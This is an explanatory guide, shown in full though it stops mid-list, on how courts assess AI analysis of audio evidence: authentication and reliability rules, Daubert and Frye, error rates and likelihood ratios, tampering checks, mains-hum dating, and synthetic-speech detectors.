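# Standards for relying on AI analysis of audio evidence in legal proceedings

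## What AI does with audio evidence and how courts test it

Audio forensics is the analysis and processing of recorded sound to help investigators or courts. The recordings come from phone calls, voicemail, police body cameras, street microphones and hidden listening devices. For most of the field's history, people examined them by ear and with laboratory instruments. AI, which in this field usually means software trained on large collections of recordings, now does part of that work. Police use its output to decide whom to investigate, and lawyers offer it as evidence in court.

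The output comes in five kinds:

- A voice comparison score. Detectives have a recorded ransom call and a taped interview with a suspect, and the software returns a number for how well the two voices match.
- A sound-event alert. Rooftop microphones pick up a bang at two in the morning, and a message reaches the police with the word "gunshot" and a street address.
- A transcript. A body-camera recording of a noisy arrest comes back as text, with a label for each speaker.
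- An enhanced recording. Two people talk in a bar, and the software turns down the music so that listeners can follow the conversation.
- A genuine-or-synthetic score. A father in a custody dispute offers a voicemail in which the mother threatens him, and a detector returns a high score for "made by a voice-cloning program".

The Audio Engineering Society's *Audio Forensics*, an overview from the professional body for sound engineers, divides the field into enhancement, authentication and comparison. Voice scores and gunshot alerts belong to comparison, but transcription does not clearly fit any of the three. In court, enhancement differs from the other uses because its output is itself a recording, which a juror may easily mistake for the original. Transcripts, voice scores, gunshot alerts and authentication findings are statements about a recording, and a juror can see that a program produced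 them.

### Authentication and reliability

Suppose a prosecutor offers a threatening voicemail, together with a software score that points to the defendant as the speaker. She must first authenticate the voicemail by showing that it is what she says it is, a message that somebody left on this phone on that date. Reliability is a separate question of whether anyone can trust the software to identify the speaker from the sound of the message. People often confuse the two, though an authentic voicemail can come with a worthless score, and a well-tested program can competently analyze a faked recording.

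In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs authentication. It requires the party offering an item to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party says it is. For a voicemail, the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine, even if she is not convinced herself, and the jury then decides whether it is. Testimony from the person who received the message will usually be enough to meet the rule's standard.

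Rule 901(b)(5) also allows a layperson to give an opinion identifying a voice, if the witness has heard the speaker at any time in circumstances that connect the voice with that person. The drafters' notes in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) add that the witness may have become familiar with the voice before or after the disputed conversation, because recognizing a voice by ear "is not a subject of expert testimony". A detective who first heard the defendant speak in an interview room, weeks after a call, can therefore identify the defendant's voice on it.

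The standard for authentication is deliberately low. The same notes treat authentication as one aspect of relevance and cite criticism that older practice spent time and money proving genuine papers authentic but did little to hinder forgers. Under the notes, meeting the requirement "by no means assures admission", since other rules may still exclude the item. It is unsettled whether so low a standard is suitable now that AI can clone voices. A draft Rule 901(c) would raise the standard when the opponent (the party resisting the evidence) gives real grounds to think AI fabricated a recording.

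Reliability falls under Rule 702, the rule on expert witnesses, and the burden is heavier. The proponent must show the judge that four things are more likely than not: that the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. The last requirement matters a lot for audio because a program that performs well on long, clean recordings may still be unsuitable for four seconds of shouting on a bad phone line.

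The "more likely than not" standard applies to these four requirements, not to the expert's conclusion. A judge may admit a voice comparison she doubts if the proponent has shown that the method and its application are sound, and the jury may still reject it. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the 2023 amendment put the standard of proof into the text of Rule 702 because many courts had treated its requirements as questions of weight for the jury, when the judge should have settled them first. In its note to the amendment, quoted by the legal commentary site JD Supra, the committee also tells forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective and so open to error.

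Authenticity and reliability are hardest to tell apart when a machine produced the evidence. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a proponent authenticate the product of a process or system by showing that it "produces an accurate result", and the drafters had X-rays and early computers in mind. The proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept that point, even though the wording resembles a reliability test. The draft commentary in Furman's report describes the threshold for authenticity as "significantly lower than that for reliability". A certificate showing that a printout came from a given program therefore does not establish that the program was right.

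Rule 702 also leaves a gap because it covers a witness who testifies as an expert. Furman writes that the rule does not clearly apply if the proponent offers the output through an officer who ran the system but knows nothing about how it works. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a commentary for civil litigators, says that AI output in civil cases usually has to satisfy only the rules on relevance and authentication, with no real hearing on reliability. A draft Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's requirements to such output, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving closer to shelving the project.

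### The Daubert and Frye tests

Rule 702 does not define "reliable", and judges have taken most of their guidance from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The Court made the trial judge a gatekeeper, who must examine the reasoning behind expert evidence before the jury hears it. It named five factors: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its operation, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. A judge can weigh some factors more heavily than others or consider additional ones. In 1999 the Court extended the gatekeeping duty from scientific testimony to technical and other specialized expertise, so the duty applies to voice comparison even if the proponent calls it a craft. Federal courts and most states now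 follow *Daubert* or something close to it.

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to admit the result of an early blood-pressure lie detector. Under Frye, a method must have gained general acceptance in its field. New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania are among the states that keep some version of this test. The judge mostly relies on the field's judgment instead of examining error rates herself, which makes the test simpler to apply, but the outcome can depend heavily on how she defines the field. Defining it is not straightforward in voice comparison. OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), a proposed standard from a US forensic science standards body, describes seven approaches in current use, some from phonetics and some from engineering, and reports that no single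 method is common to all practitioners.

### Errors, base rates and likelihood ratios

Error rates appear by name in Daubert, and "the error rate" is an ambiguous phrase. A tool that looks for something can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm reports a match or an event that is not there, and a miss fails to report one that is. Each has its own rate with its own denominator:

false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all the test items where the thing is absent

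miss rate = misses ÷ all the test items where the thing is present

A study that OSAC cites shows why both matter. The linguist Oscar Tosi tested the "voiceprint" technique, in which examiners compared pictures of speech by eye, and found 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations under laboratory conditions. A false identification is a false alarm, and it can put an innocent person under suspicion. A false elimination is a miss, and it lets the right person go. Averaging the two would hide the difference. (Speech scientists have since rejected the technique.)

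Most software tools produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. For example, a hypothetical tool might have 2% false alarms and 20% misses at a strict threshold, and 8% of each at a looser one. Its equal error rate, the value at which the two rates meet, is 8%. Engineers like this figure because it lets them rank systems without arguing about thresholds. It is less useful to a court because the threshold used in the case may have been different, and because the figure gives a wrongful accusation and a missed identification the same weight.

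Neither rate alone is enough to judge how likely a particular alarm is to be correct. The user also needs the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is among the items examined. For example, if a bank runs 10,000 notes through a checking machine and 100 of them are counterfeit, the base rate is 1%. If the machine flags 90% of the counterfeits and 5% of the genuine notes, it flags 90 counterfeits and 495 genuine notes. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged notes are counterfeit, even though the false alarm rate is 5%. Accuracy is no better a guide, because this machine classifies about 95% of the notes correctly, while a broken one that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

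The likelihood ratio separates what the tool contributes from what the base rate contributes. It is the probability of the observed evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the competing hypothesis is true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | hypothesis 1) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis 2)

The upright bar means "given". For a flagged note the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so a flag is 18 times as probable from a counterfeit as from a genuine note. Bayes' rule then gives the way to combine this with what was known before:

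prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. The prior odds here are 100 counterfeits to 9,900 genuine notes, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by the machine's likelihood ratio of 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 99. The probability that the note is counterfeit is therefore 18 ÷ (18 + 99), or about 15%, the same answer as the count. Now suppose the note comes from a bundle in which half the notes are fake. The likelihood ratio is still 18, but the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 18 to 1 and the probability is about 95%.

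In voice comparison, the evidence is what the analysis finds in a questioned recording (the one in dispute) and a known recording (one of an identified person). In OSAC's account, the two hypotheses are that the same person produced both samples and that two different people did. A likelihood ratio of 18 would mean that the findings are 18 times as probable if the same person produced both samples as if different people did. Concluding from this ratio alone that the defendant is 18 times as likely to be the speaker as not is a common error called the prosecutor's fallacy. Those are posterior odds, which also depend on the other evidence in the case. An expert who works with likelihood ratios should therefore leave the prior odds to the judge or jury, who have heard that evidence.

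Calibration converts a program's raw scores into likelihood ratios that accurately represent the strength of the evidence. Analysts commonly assess those ratios with a measure called Cllr.

### Why a good lead can be poor proof

An AI analysis of audio can justify further investigation without being strong enough to justify a conviction, just as a 15% chance that a banknote is counterfeit is a good reason to examine it but not to convict the customer who handed it over. Much of the disagreement about whether a tool is "good enough" comes from people having different uses in mind.

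Under Rule 1101(d), the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries, preliminary examinations or the issuing of arrest and search warrants. An officer can therefore include a voice score or a gunshot alert in a warrant application without a Rule 702 hearing. The Constitution still requires probable cause for the warrant, which the Supreme Court has declined to define as a percentage but which falls well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The exemption also covers bail and sentencing, so AI tools need not satisfy those rules there, even though a person's liberty depends directly on the decision.

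A lower standard makes sense at the start because a wrong lead can do little harm, provided that someone checks it and drops it when it fails. Passing a further check raises the odds that the lead is right. If a second examination of the banknote also had a likelihood ratio of 18, the odds would rise from 18 to 99 to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the second check does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Two machines that both examine the ink will make the same mistake when a counterfeit has good ink. Likewise, a detective who sees the program's score before listening to the two recordings and then agrees with it adds much less evidence than a phone record that puts the suspect on the call.

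## Preserving a recording and checking it for edits

Cutting words out of a recorded sentence leaves the speaker's voice unchanged, so an accurate voice score does not reveal the cut. An examiner therefore secures the recording and looks for edits before anyone runs an AI tool on it.

### From the phone to the working copy

The main US guidance comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of forensic practitioners. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Forensic Audio* (version 2.5, 2022) defines an original as "the first manifestation of sound in a recoverable stored format" and tells laboratories to ask for it, or for the earliest generation that survives. Copying an analog tape always adds some noise, but a digital copy that contains exactly the same bits as the original is just as good.

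It is best to obtain the recording device itself or its memory card. The device holds the file in its native format along with the recorder's settings and internal clock, and the examiner can make test recordings on it. If the owner will not hand it over, the next best options are, in order, a forensic image (a bit-for-bit copy of the whole storage), an image of the file alone, and an ordinary file copy. Converted exports and recordings taken from a headphone socket rank lower. SWGDE advises against ever playing the sound through a loudspeaker into another microphone, as many people do to save a voicemail.

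The examiner also needs background information about the recording. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication* (version 1.3, 2018) lists the questions to ask at intake: which device and microphone were used, on what date, in what room, who was there, what powered the recorder, and what the other side disputes. Tests can show only whether a recording is consistent with a particular account of how it was made, not that it is authentic in general. SWGDE also tells examiners to guard against biasing information, so an examiner should know that somebody alleges a cut at a certain sentence, but not that the suspect has two earlier convictions.

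A hash is a short number that a fixed formula computes from every bit of a file. A common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing even one bit of the file produces a very different hash. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash can be treated as identical. Many laboratories also record an older hash called MD5, but it is now easy to create two different files with the same MD5 hash, so SHA-256 is the one to rely on.

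A hash can show that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, but not whether it was altered before then. SWGIT's *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, guidance from a working group on forensic imaging, similarly distinguishes integrity (the file is complete and unaltered since acquisition) from authenticity. A recording that was forged before it was hashed will still match its hash. For the period before the first hash, a court depends on the custody record, which lists everyone who held the recording and when. A hash taken on the day of the call is therefore much more useful than one taken a year later.

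The examiner then stores the original and works on a duplicate, logging the program, version and settings used for each conversion. Forensic Magazine's *When Voices Lie* describes a case in which the examiner used Audacity 3.7.1 to convert an iPhone-type M4A file to uncompressed WAV before inspecting the waveform. That is a reasonable way to make a working copy for analysis software, but it does not restore detail that the M4A compression removed, and the WAV file has a new header, so the examiner still has to study the M4A file itself.

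### Why a forwarded copy loses evidence

Many recordings reach a lawyer through a messaging app. These apps commonly decode the sound, compress it again at lower quality and write a new file with new dates. The words sound the same, but the examiner loses the header that the phone wrote, some or all of the pattern that the phone's compression left in the sound, and often the faint low-frequency hum that might have dated the recording. The second round of compression is also one of the signs of editing. Exporting a file from a cloud service or an audio program can cause the same problems. According to SWGDE, an uncompressed copy may still be useful, but an examiner can no longer analyze the original file format.

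Some apps, however, send a file unchanged if the user attaches it as a document, and comparing the hashes of the sent and received files will show whether that happened. If someone recorded a voice message inside the app, the app's file is the original, and the earliest copy is usually on the sender's phone.

### Traces in the file

An audio file holds compressed sound in a container, along with metadata such as the device model, the recording time and the name of the software that saved the file. Devices and editing programs arrange these fields differently, so the examiner makes test recordings on the same device, or at least the same model, and compares their layout byte by byte with that of the file in question.

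In a sample case from SWGDE's authentication guide, one party says that a short recording from an Olympus WS-321M is continuous, and the other says that somebody paused the recorder. The laboratory made continuous, paused and stopped recordings on its own WS-321M, and also cut a piece out of the disputed file with the editing program Adobe Audition. The headers of the disputed file and the paused test file both contained the words "OLYMPUS" and "WS321M". Editing removed both words and added "AdobeAudition". The recorder's time stamps also indicated a 36-second session, with 4 seconds of recording and 32 of pause. The laboratory concluded that the file was consistent with an original containing a pause at about 2.7 seconds.

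SWGDE limits that lesson to Olympus files in this format. In other recordings, a phone's built-in editor may leave a header that still looks like the phone's own, and a person with the right tools can rewrite a header by hand. A header that names an editing program shows that the program saved the file, but not that anyone changed the words, since people also use such programs to rename a recording or trim silence from the end.

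Compression leaves traces that are harder to fake. Formats such as MP3 and AAC divide the sound into short frames, turn each frame into numbers describing its frequencies, and round those numbers to save space. Suppose the first compression rounds to multiples of 3, giving 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If a second compression rounds those to multiples of 2, with ties going up, the results are 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 16. The values 2, 8 and 14 never occur. A file compressed only once, to multiples of 2, would contain them, so gaps like these suggest double compression. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (2022) treats double compression as a sign of manipulation because an edited file is usually compressed again when it is saved.

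The frames can also help locate the edit. AAC, which most phones use, typically works in frames of 1,024 samples. A cut rarely removes a multiple of 1,024 samples, so the first compression's frames after the cut no longer line up with those before it. A pause leaves no such shift, because it happens before the recorder compresses the audio.

Double compression on its own is weak evidence of tampering, since messaging apps and backup services also produce it. A file without double compression may still have been edited. Some programs cut compressed audio at frame boundaries without compressing it again, and a recording that was originally uncompressed will show only one round of compression after editing.

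### Traces in the sound

The examiner listens to the unprocessed recording several times, focusing separately on the voices, the background and any odd noises, and then looks at the waveform. The crudest edit is a butt splice, which joins two pieces of sound with no fade. The waveform usually jumps at the join, and a listener may hear a click. The teaching notes *Forensic Audio Analysis* describe using software to search for the largest jumps between neighboring samples. A knock on the microphone also produces large jumps, so the search can give false alarms. It also detects careless edits much better than careful ones, because a crossfade of a few milliseconds removes the jump at a splice.

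Background noise is harder to match. A fan, traffic or a distant television normally carries on while people talk, so a sudden change in its level or tone may mark an edit. The software separates the noise from the speech, then compares the noise from one moment to the next. *Digital Audio Tampering Detection Based on ENF Spatio-temporal Features Representation Learning* (2022) notes that noise is often unpredictable and that very short recordings contain too little of it to sample. A change can also have an innocent cause, such as somebody switching the fan off or a phone's automatic noise reduction turning the background up and down.

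Reverberation is the trail of echoes that a room adds to each sound. Echoes last longer in a tiled bathroom than in a carpeted bedroom, so if a sentence recorded in one is inserted into a recording from the other, its echoes will fade at a different rate from those around it. Comparing echoes across a recording is a good way to find material from elsewhere, but it will generally miss the deletion of a few words from one conversation in one room, which is often what the parties are arguing about. It also gives false alarms when a speaker turns away or walks into the hall.

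SWGDE's guide adds measurements of the recorder's electronics, such as DC offset, a small constant voltage that shifts the whole waveform above or below zero. If the offset changes partway through a recording, the sound may have come from two devices, but a different microphone setting or a change of location can also change the offset.

All these checks look for flaws inside the file. *Audio Cross Verification Using Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test* (Lei, Wonghirundacha and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check can at most report no evidence of tampering, because somebody may have edited the sound seamlessly. The paper's method instead compares a clip with a longer, trusted recording. A program aligns the two twice, first assuming that the clip is an unbroken excerpt and then allowing for insertions, deletions and replacements, and tests which alignment fits the sound better.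 The result does not depend on how well an edit was hidden. In a legal case, the trusted copy might be on a police server or the other party's phone, and asking for it is worthwhile before paying for more elaborate tests.

### Matching mains hum to the power grid

The power grid can sometimes serve as the outside reference. Grids supply alternating current at a nominal 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The actual frequency drifts by small fractions of a hertz, falling when demand exceeds generation and rising when there is too much power. At any moment, the drift is practically the same across the whole grid. A recorder that is plugged in or close to mains equipment may pick up the mains hum, including its drift. Electric network frequency (ENF) analysis uses this recorded drift.

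The examiner filters out everything except a narrow band around the mains frequency, or around a multiple of it such as 120 Hz, and measures the hum's frequency every second or so. The result is a trace such as 60.012, 60.011, 60.008. Software then compares this trace with a log from the same grid. *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings* (2020) describes one such source, a network of sensors across North America called FNET. A common measure of the match is the normalized cross-correlation:

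R(τ) = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(r(t+τ) − r̄) ÷ √[Σ (x(t) − x̄)² × Σ (r(t+τ) − r̄)²]

Here x is the trace from the recording, r is the grid log, τ is the position in the log, and the bars mark averages over the stretch being compared. A value of 1 means the two curves have the same shape, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Subtracting the averages removes any constant error caused by a recorder clock that runs slightly fast or slow.

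Testing one claimed time is much easier than searching for an unknown one. A year's log with one reading per second has about 31.5 million possible starting points, and a short trace will match some of them well by chance. In a 2009 study of this problem, the Dutch forensic researchers Maarten Huijbregtse and Zeno Geradts treated recordings under ten minutes as short, and the method has inherent limits for such recordings. There is no sharp cutoff, since a few minutes of unusual drift can be more distinctive than half an hour of steady frequency.

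Recordings often have no usable hum. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026), which covers hum in both the sound and the lighting of videos, reports that the usual way of extracting frequency gave a usable trace from only 10% of recordings, while a method based on the Hilbert transform gave one from 38%. Battery power, phone codecs that cut low frequencies, loud noise, distortion and the lack of a log for the right grid and date all contribute to failed matches. SWGDE's sample recording contained no detectable hum.

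The same work distinguishes the presence of hum, which is weak evidence, from a match with the grid. AI-generated video can contain a line in the right frequency band, but a generator does not measure a live grid, so it ordinarily cannot reproduce the grid's frequency drift on a particular evening. A determined forger with access to the log could remove the hum and add one that matches. Lei and colleagues cite work showing that similar countermeasures can defeat many tampering checks that otherwise perform well. A match also dates only the hum, and the speech may be older. If somebody plays an old recording in a room with mains equipment and records it again, the new file may contain the hum from both occasions.

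*Audio Tampering Detection Based on Shallow and Deep Feature Representation Learning* (2022) distinguishes this database comparison from a second use of ENF, checking the hum for consistency within the recording, which needs no log. Hum is a regular wave, and a cut usually makes it jump to a different point in its cycle. At exactly 60 Hz, removing 7.405 seconds takes out 444.3 cycles, and the extra 0.3 of a cycle appears as a jump of 108 degrees. Removing 7.4 seconds takes out exactly 444 cycles and leaves no jump. If the examiner can reliably see only jumps of more than 10 degrees, they will miss about one random cut in 18. Pausing the recording also causes a jump, so this test cannot distinguish a pause from a deletion.

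### What the professional guidance requires

SWGDE's 2018 authentication guide is the most specific of the freely available documents. It requires examiners to use peer-reviewed methods, run every applicable test available to them, and never rely on a single analysis. They must record the test plan, the data and the criteria behind the decision. The result can be "consistent with an original", "inconclusive" or "inconsistent with an original", and the report should not imply 100% certainty unless it concerns a known alteration. SWGDE bases its advice to cross-check several tests partly on Koenig and Lacey (2009). *Forensic Authentication of Digital Audio Recordings* sets out a formal laboratory procedure and illustrates it with four cases.

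The guide sets no maximum error rate for any test, which is a weakness under Daubert, and it gives no method for combining results into a likelihood ratio. A single re-encoding can affect the header, the spectrum and the compression traces at once, so ten "consistent" results are not ten independent checks.

SWGDE's list of current documents, with entries up to July 2026, still includes the 2018 guide and has no title on synthetic audio. The practitioner post *A Forensic Perspective on Detecting AI‑Generated Audio* (2026) treats that gap as a sign that validated methods are lacking. Synthetic speech detectors therefore need their own testing, and a finding of "no edits" does not rule out a cloned voice.

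The European counterpart is the *Best Practice Manual for Digital Audio Authenticity Analysis* from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). The manual covers technical procedures, hardware and software, quality principles and training, according to *European forensic experts have published for the first time a practical guide*, an announcement from Fraunhofer IDMT, the research institute of one of its main authors. The *Guidance* page of IAFPA, the international association for forensic phonetics, lists the manual among its casework resources, alongside laboratory standards such as ISO/IEC 17025.

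The Audio Engineering Society's standards are older and narrower. AES (1996), the recommended practice AES27, covers custody, labeling and the documentation of everything done to a recording, but expressly excludes authenticity analysis. AES (2000), the standard AES43, sets a minimum procedure for authentication, including critical listening and examination of the tape under a microscope, but it applies only to analog tape and so does not cover phone recordings. The Society now links to SWGDE for current guidelines.

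### Signed records and watermarks

Some newer systems are meant to document a file from the moment it is created. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A device or program that supports it computes a hash of the audio, writes a statement of what it did (for example, "recorded" or "trimmed"), and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. If somebody later changes the audio without making a new record, the check fails.

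A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that the signed content has not changed since, but not that the sound was real. Somebody could play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a signing recorder and get a properly signed recording. Some formal standards for this are still being drafted. *Draft 2 of HSTP-MMAuth* (Sodagar, 2026) sets out a framework for a group at the International Telecommunication Union, and *Media authenticity* (ISO/IEC, 2026) is a draft amendment to a standard for 3D audio.

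An audio watermark is a faint pattern that a program mixes into the sound itself, so it can survive some copying that would strip a signed record from the container. Several makers of voice generators add one to their output. If the maker's detector finds the pattern, that is good evidence that the generator produced at least part of the sound, subject to the detector's false alarm rate.

A court can infer almost nothing from the absence of a signed record or watermark. The Olympus recording in SWGDE's sample case dates from 2013, years before C2PA existed. Messaging apps often remove signed records, and many voice generators add no watermark. If, for example, 99% of genuine phone recordings and 98% of fake ones arrive without a signed record, the likelihood ratio for "fake" when the record is missing is 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99, which barely changes the odds.

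### A spliced phone recording, step by step

Suppose Reyes gives the police a recording of her former business partner, Doyle, in which he says, "I'll burn the place down." Doyle agrees that the voice is his, but says that his sentence began "You must be mad if you think" and that somebody cut those words out.

Reyes first emails an MP3. The examiner declines to rely on it and asks for the phone, which Reyes hands over. The examiner images the phone's storage and finds an M4A file 6 minutes and 12 seconds long. He computes its SHA-256 hash, starts the laboratory's custody log, and decodes a duplicate to WAV, noting the program and version. Reyes tells him that she made the recording in her kitchen with the phone's own app, on speaker, without stopping. He searches the phone and its backup for an earlier version and asks Doyle for one, but finds none.

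He then makes three test recordings on the same phone: one continuous, one with a pause, and one that he trims in the app and saves again. The disputed file's header matches the trimmed recording's header and differs from the other two. The disputed file also has traces of double compression. So far this shows only that somebody re-saved the file, and Reyes might have done that to remove silence at the end.

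The waveform has no click near the disputed sentence, and the reverberation is the same throughout. But at 3 minutes 41.2 seconds, just before the word "I'll", the phase of the refrigerator's 120 Hz hum jumps by 95 degrees, and the background noise changes. A pause in recording could explain both changes, but not why the frames of the first compression are offset by 311 samples after that point. The examiner tries to match the hum to the grid log for the claimed evening, but the segments before and after the jump are each under four minutes long and the frequency was steady, so he records the test as inconclusive.

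His report might end like this:

> The submitted file is inconsistent with an original, continuous recording made by this phone's recording app. The findings support an edit at about 3 minutes 41 seconds, made after the phone first compressed the sound. They do not establish which words, if any, the edit removed, who made it, or why.

In the report, the examiner does not call the recording fake, because most of it may be exactly what the phone picked up. The examiner also does not confirm Doyle's version of the sentence, because the missing sound could have been a cough. The examiner attaches the hashes, the test recordings and the inconclusive grid result so that an expert for either side can repeat the work.

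## Deciding whether a recording is AI-generated

A file can pass every check for edits and still contain a cloned voice. If someone types a threat into a voice generator and plays the result into a voicemail system over the phone, the system makes a genuine, unbroken recording of a sentence that nobody spoke. Synthetic-speech detectors are programs designed to distinguish such speech from human speech, usually by returning a score such as "86% likely to be fake".

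### How detectors work

To build a detector, a developer starts with two large collections of recordings, one of human speech and one of speech from voice generators. Software cuts the recordings into clips a few seconds long and converts each clip into numbers. Some of these numbers describe how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies, and others describe pitch, loudness and timing. Many newer systems take their numbers from a large neural network trained on unlabeled audio to capture general patterns of speech. The developer then trains a classifier to give high scores to the fake clips and low scores to the genuine ones.

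No one specifies which features the classifier should use. It may rely on faint regularities from the vocoder, the last stage of a generator, which turns a description of the sound into a waveform, or on something unrelated to synthesis. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller et al., 2021) showed that in one widely used dataset, the length of the silence around the speech helped to distinguish fake recordings from real ones. A detector that relies on this cue will perform poorly on recordings such as voicemails, even if it does well in laboratory tests.

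This dependence on training examples explains most of the loss of accuracy in real cases. A new generator leaves different or fainter traces, so the detector misses its fakes. A traditional phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, and the codec discards detail within that band, so many traces disappear before anyone records the call. Background noise covers some of the rest. Calls can also cause false alarms, because phones suppress noise automatically and some apps compress speech with neural networks that work much like a vocoder. A human voice may therefore reach the detector with machine-made traces.

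### Error rates in competitions and in the field

The usual benchmark is ASVspoof, a series of open competitions for detector developers. The fifth edition, in 2024, drew on about 2,000 speakers and included compressed audio and fakes designed to fool detectors. An established detector that the organizers ran for comparison had an equal error rate of about 29%. The best entry limited to the organizers' training data reached 8.6%, and the best entry allowed to add outside data and pretrained networks reached 2.6%.

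Even the winner's equal error rate of 2.6% slightly understates the error to expect in a laboratory, because organizers calculate that rate after the test, when they know the answers, while a laboratory must fix its threshold beforehand.

Field tests use fakes that people have circulated. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected material from social media and from users of a detection website, then ran open-source detectors on it. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine recording. This value is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a coin toss. For audio, it was 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks, a drop that would take a nearly perfect detector almost down to guessing. Commercial detectors and those the researchers retrained on similar material did better, but neither group matched human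 forensic analysts.

Voice generators have improved since 2024, so neither test gives an error rate for a recording made this year. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, which the National Center for State Courts also carries, calls detection "brittle" and says detectors often need recalibrating when a new generator comes out. A vendor's figure from last year may therefore not apply to recordings made with newer generators.

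### Comparing a speaker with a clone of the same speaker

Most detectors apply one model to every voice. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, *Forensic Science International*, January 2026) proposes a speaker-specific method instead. It builds one model of a person's real speech and another of clones of that person's voice, then tests which model a given sound fits better.

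The sounds are mostly vowels, and the main measurements are formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth. The first formant falls as the tongue rises, the second rises as the tongue moves forward, and the third usually falls when the lips are rounded. An expert can explain these relationships to a jury. Yang and colleagues contrast this approach with neural networks and write that no court has accepted the networks' scores as decisive forensic evidence.

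The researchers used recordings of six speakers, three women and three men. Four speakers' recordings came from YouTube interviews with background noise and overlapping talk, and two came from public datasets of clean studio speech. They cloned the voices with two commercial tools, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI, and generated more than 250 sentences per speaker. For each speaker, they fitted one statistical model to the genuine sounds and another to the cloned ones, then used both models to compute likelihood ratios. As a control, they tried to distinguish between genuine recordings of the same person made in two different sessions, usually more than three years apart.

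The table gives equal error rates, from the best speaker to the worst in each group.

| Comparison | YouTube speakers | Studio speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Real or clone, vowel in "foot" | 4.4–7.5% | 11.1–15.1% |
| Real or clone, formants averaged over all vowels | 21.1–32.6% | 28.2–37.6% |
| Real or clone, general spectrum (MFCCs) | 27.5–35.1% | 34.2–36.7% |
| Real or clone, long-term pitch | 31.4–38.1% | 42.0–42.1% |
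| Two genuine sessions, vowel in "foot" | 16.8–28.3% | 22.2–23.1% |

The vowel in "foot" separated real from cloned speech best for all six speakers. Long-term averages did poorly, and pitch was close to useless, probably because a generator can copy it easily. This is a problem for reusing voice comparison software to detect fakes, since a clone is meant to match the speaker on those general features.

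The researchers point out that clones were easier to tell from a speaker's real voice than that speaker's later recordings were, and they infer that the cloning tools miss some phonetic detail. But the method also separated two sets of genuine recordings much better than chance (last row of the table), so some of what it measures must be age, microphone or speaking style. A genuine voicemail recorded on a bad day may therefore fit the model of the speaker's ordinary speech poorly, and an examiner could mistake the poor fit for a sign of cloning.

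The error rates also apply to single vowels. An examiner can combine many vowels from a long recording, but a four-second threat may contain no "foot" vowel. The examiner would also need clones made with the forger's tool, which is normally unknown. The researchers did not test phone codecs. With six speakers and two tools, the study supports further work and perhaps a supplementary opinion, but does not establish an error rate for casework.

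### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings and misses 5% of fakes, and a court system runs it on 10,000 recordings, of which 2% are fake. It flags 190 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine recordings. Only 190 of the 680 flagged recordings, or about 28%, are fake.

This detector is 19 times as likely to raise an alarm on an AI-generated recording as on a genuine one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05). If noise and a phone codec raise both error rates to 20%, the ratio drops to 4 and fewer than 8% of alarms are correct.

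The 2% figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many recordings offered in court are fake, and disputed recordings are unlikely to be typical. In a single case, the starting probability has to come from the other evidence. If that evidence suggests a 50% chance that the recording is fake, an alarm from the detector with a 5% error rate raises the chance to 95%, while no alarm still leaves it at 5%.

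A percentage score is easy to misread as the probability that the recording is fake. Suppose half the developer's recordings were fake and the scores are well calibrated for that mixture. A score of "86% fake" then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.86 ÷ 0.14, or about 6. If 2% of recordings are fake where the detector is used, the probability that a recording with this score is fake is about 11%.

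Some detection tools give a percentage score, like the one in the title of *86% fake*, an article by the law firm Kennedys. The firm notes that many of these tools are proprietary, and it regards manual validation as essential. Extracts in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules criticize tools that give a percentage without considering other explanations, such as compression.

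### What a detector report must contain

A court cannot use a bare score. A report that somebody else can check needs at least the following:

- The hash of the file tested, with its history of copying and conversion, and whether the examiner tested the whole file or chosen parts.
- The name, version and settings of the detector, the raw score, and the threshold, which the examiner should fix before running the test.
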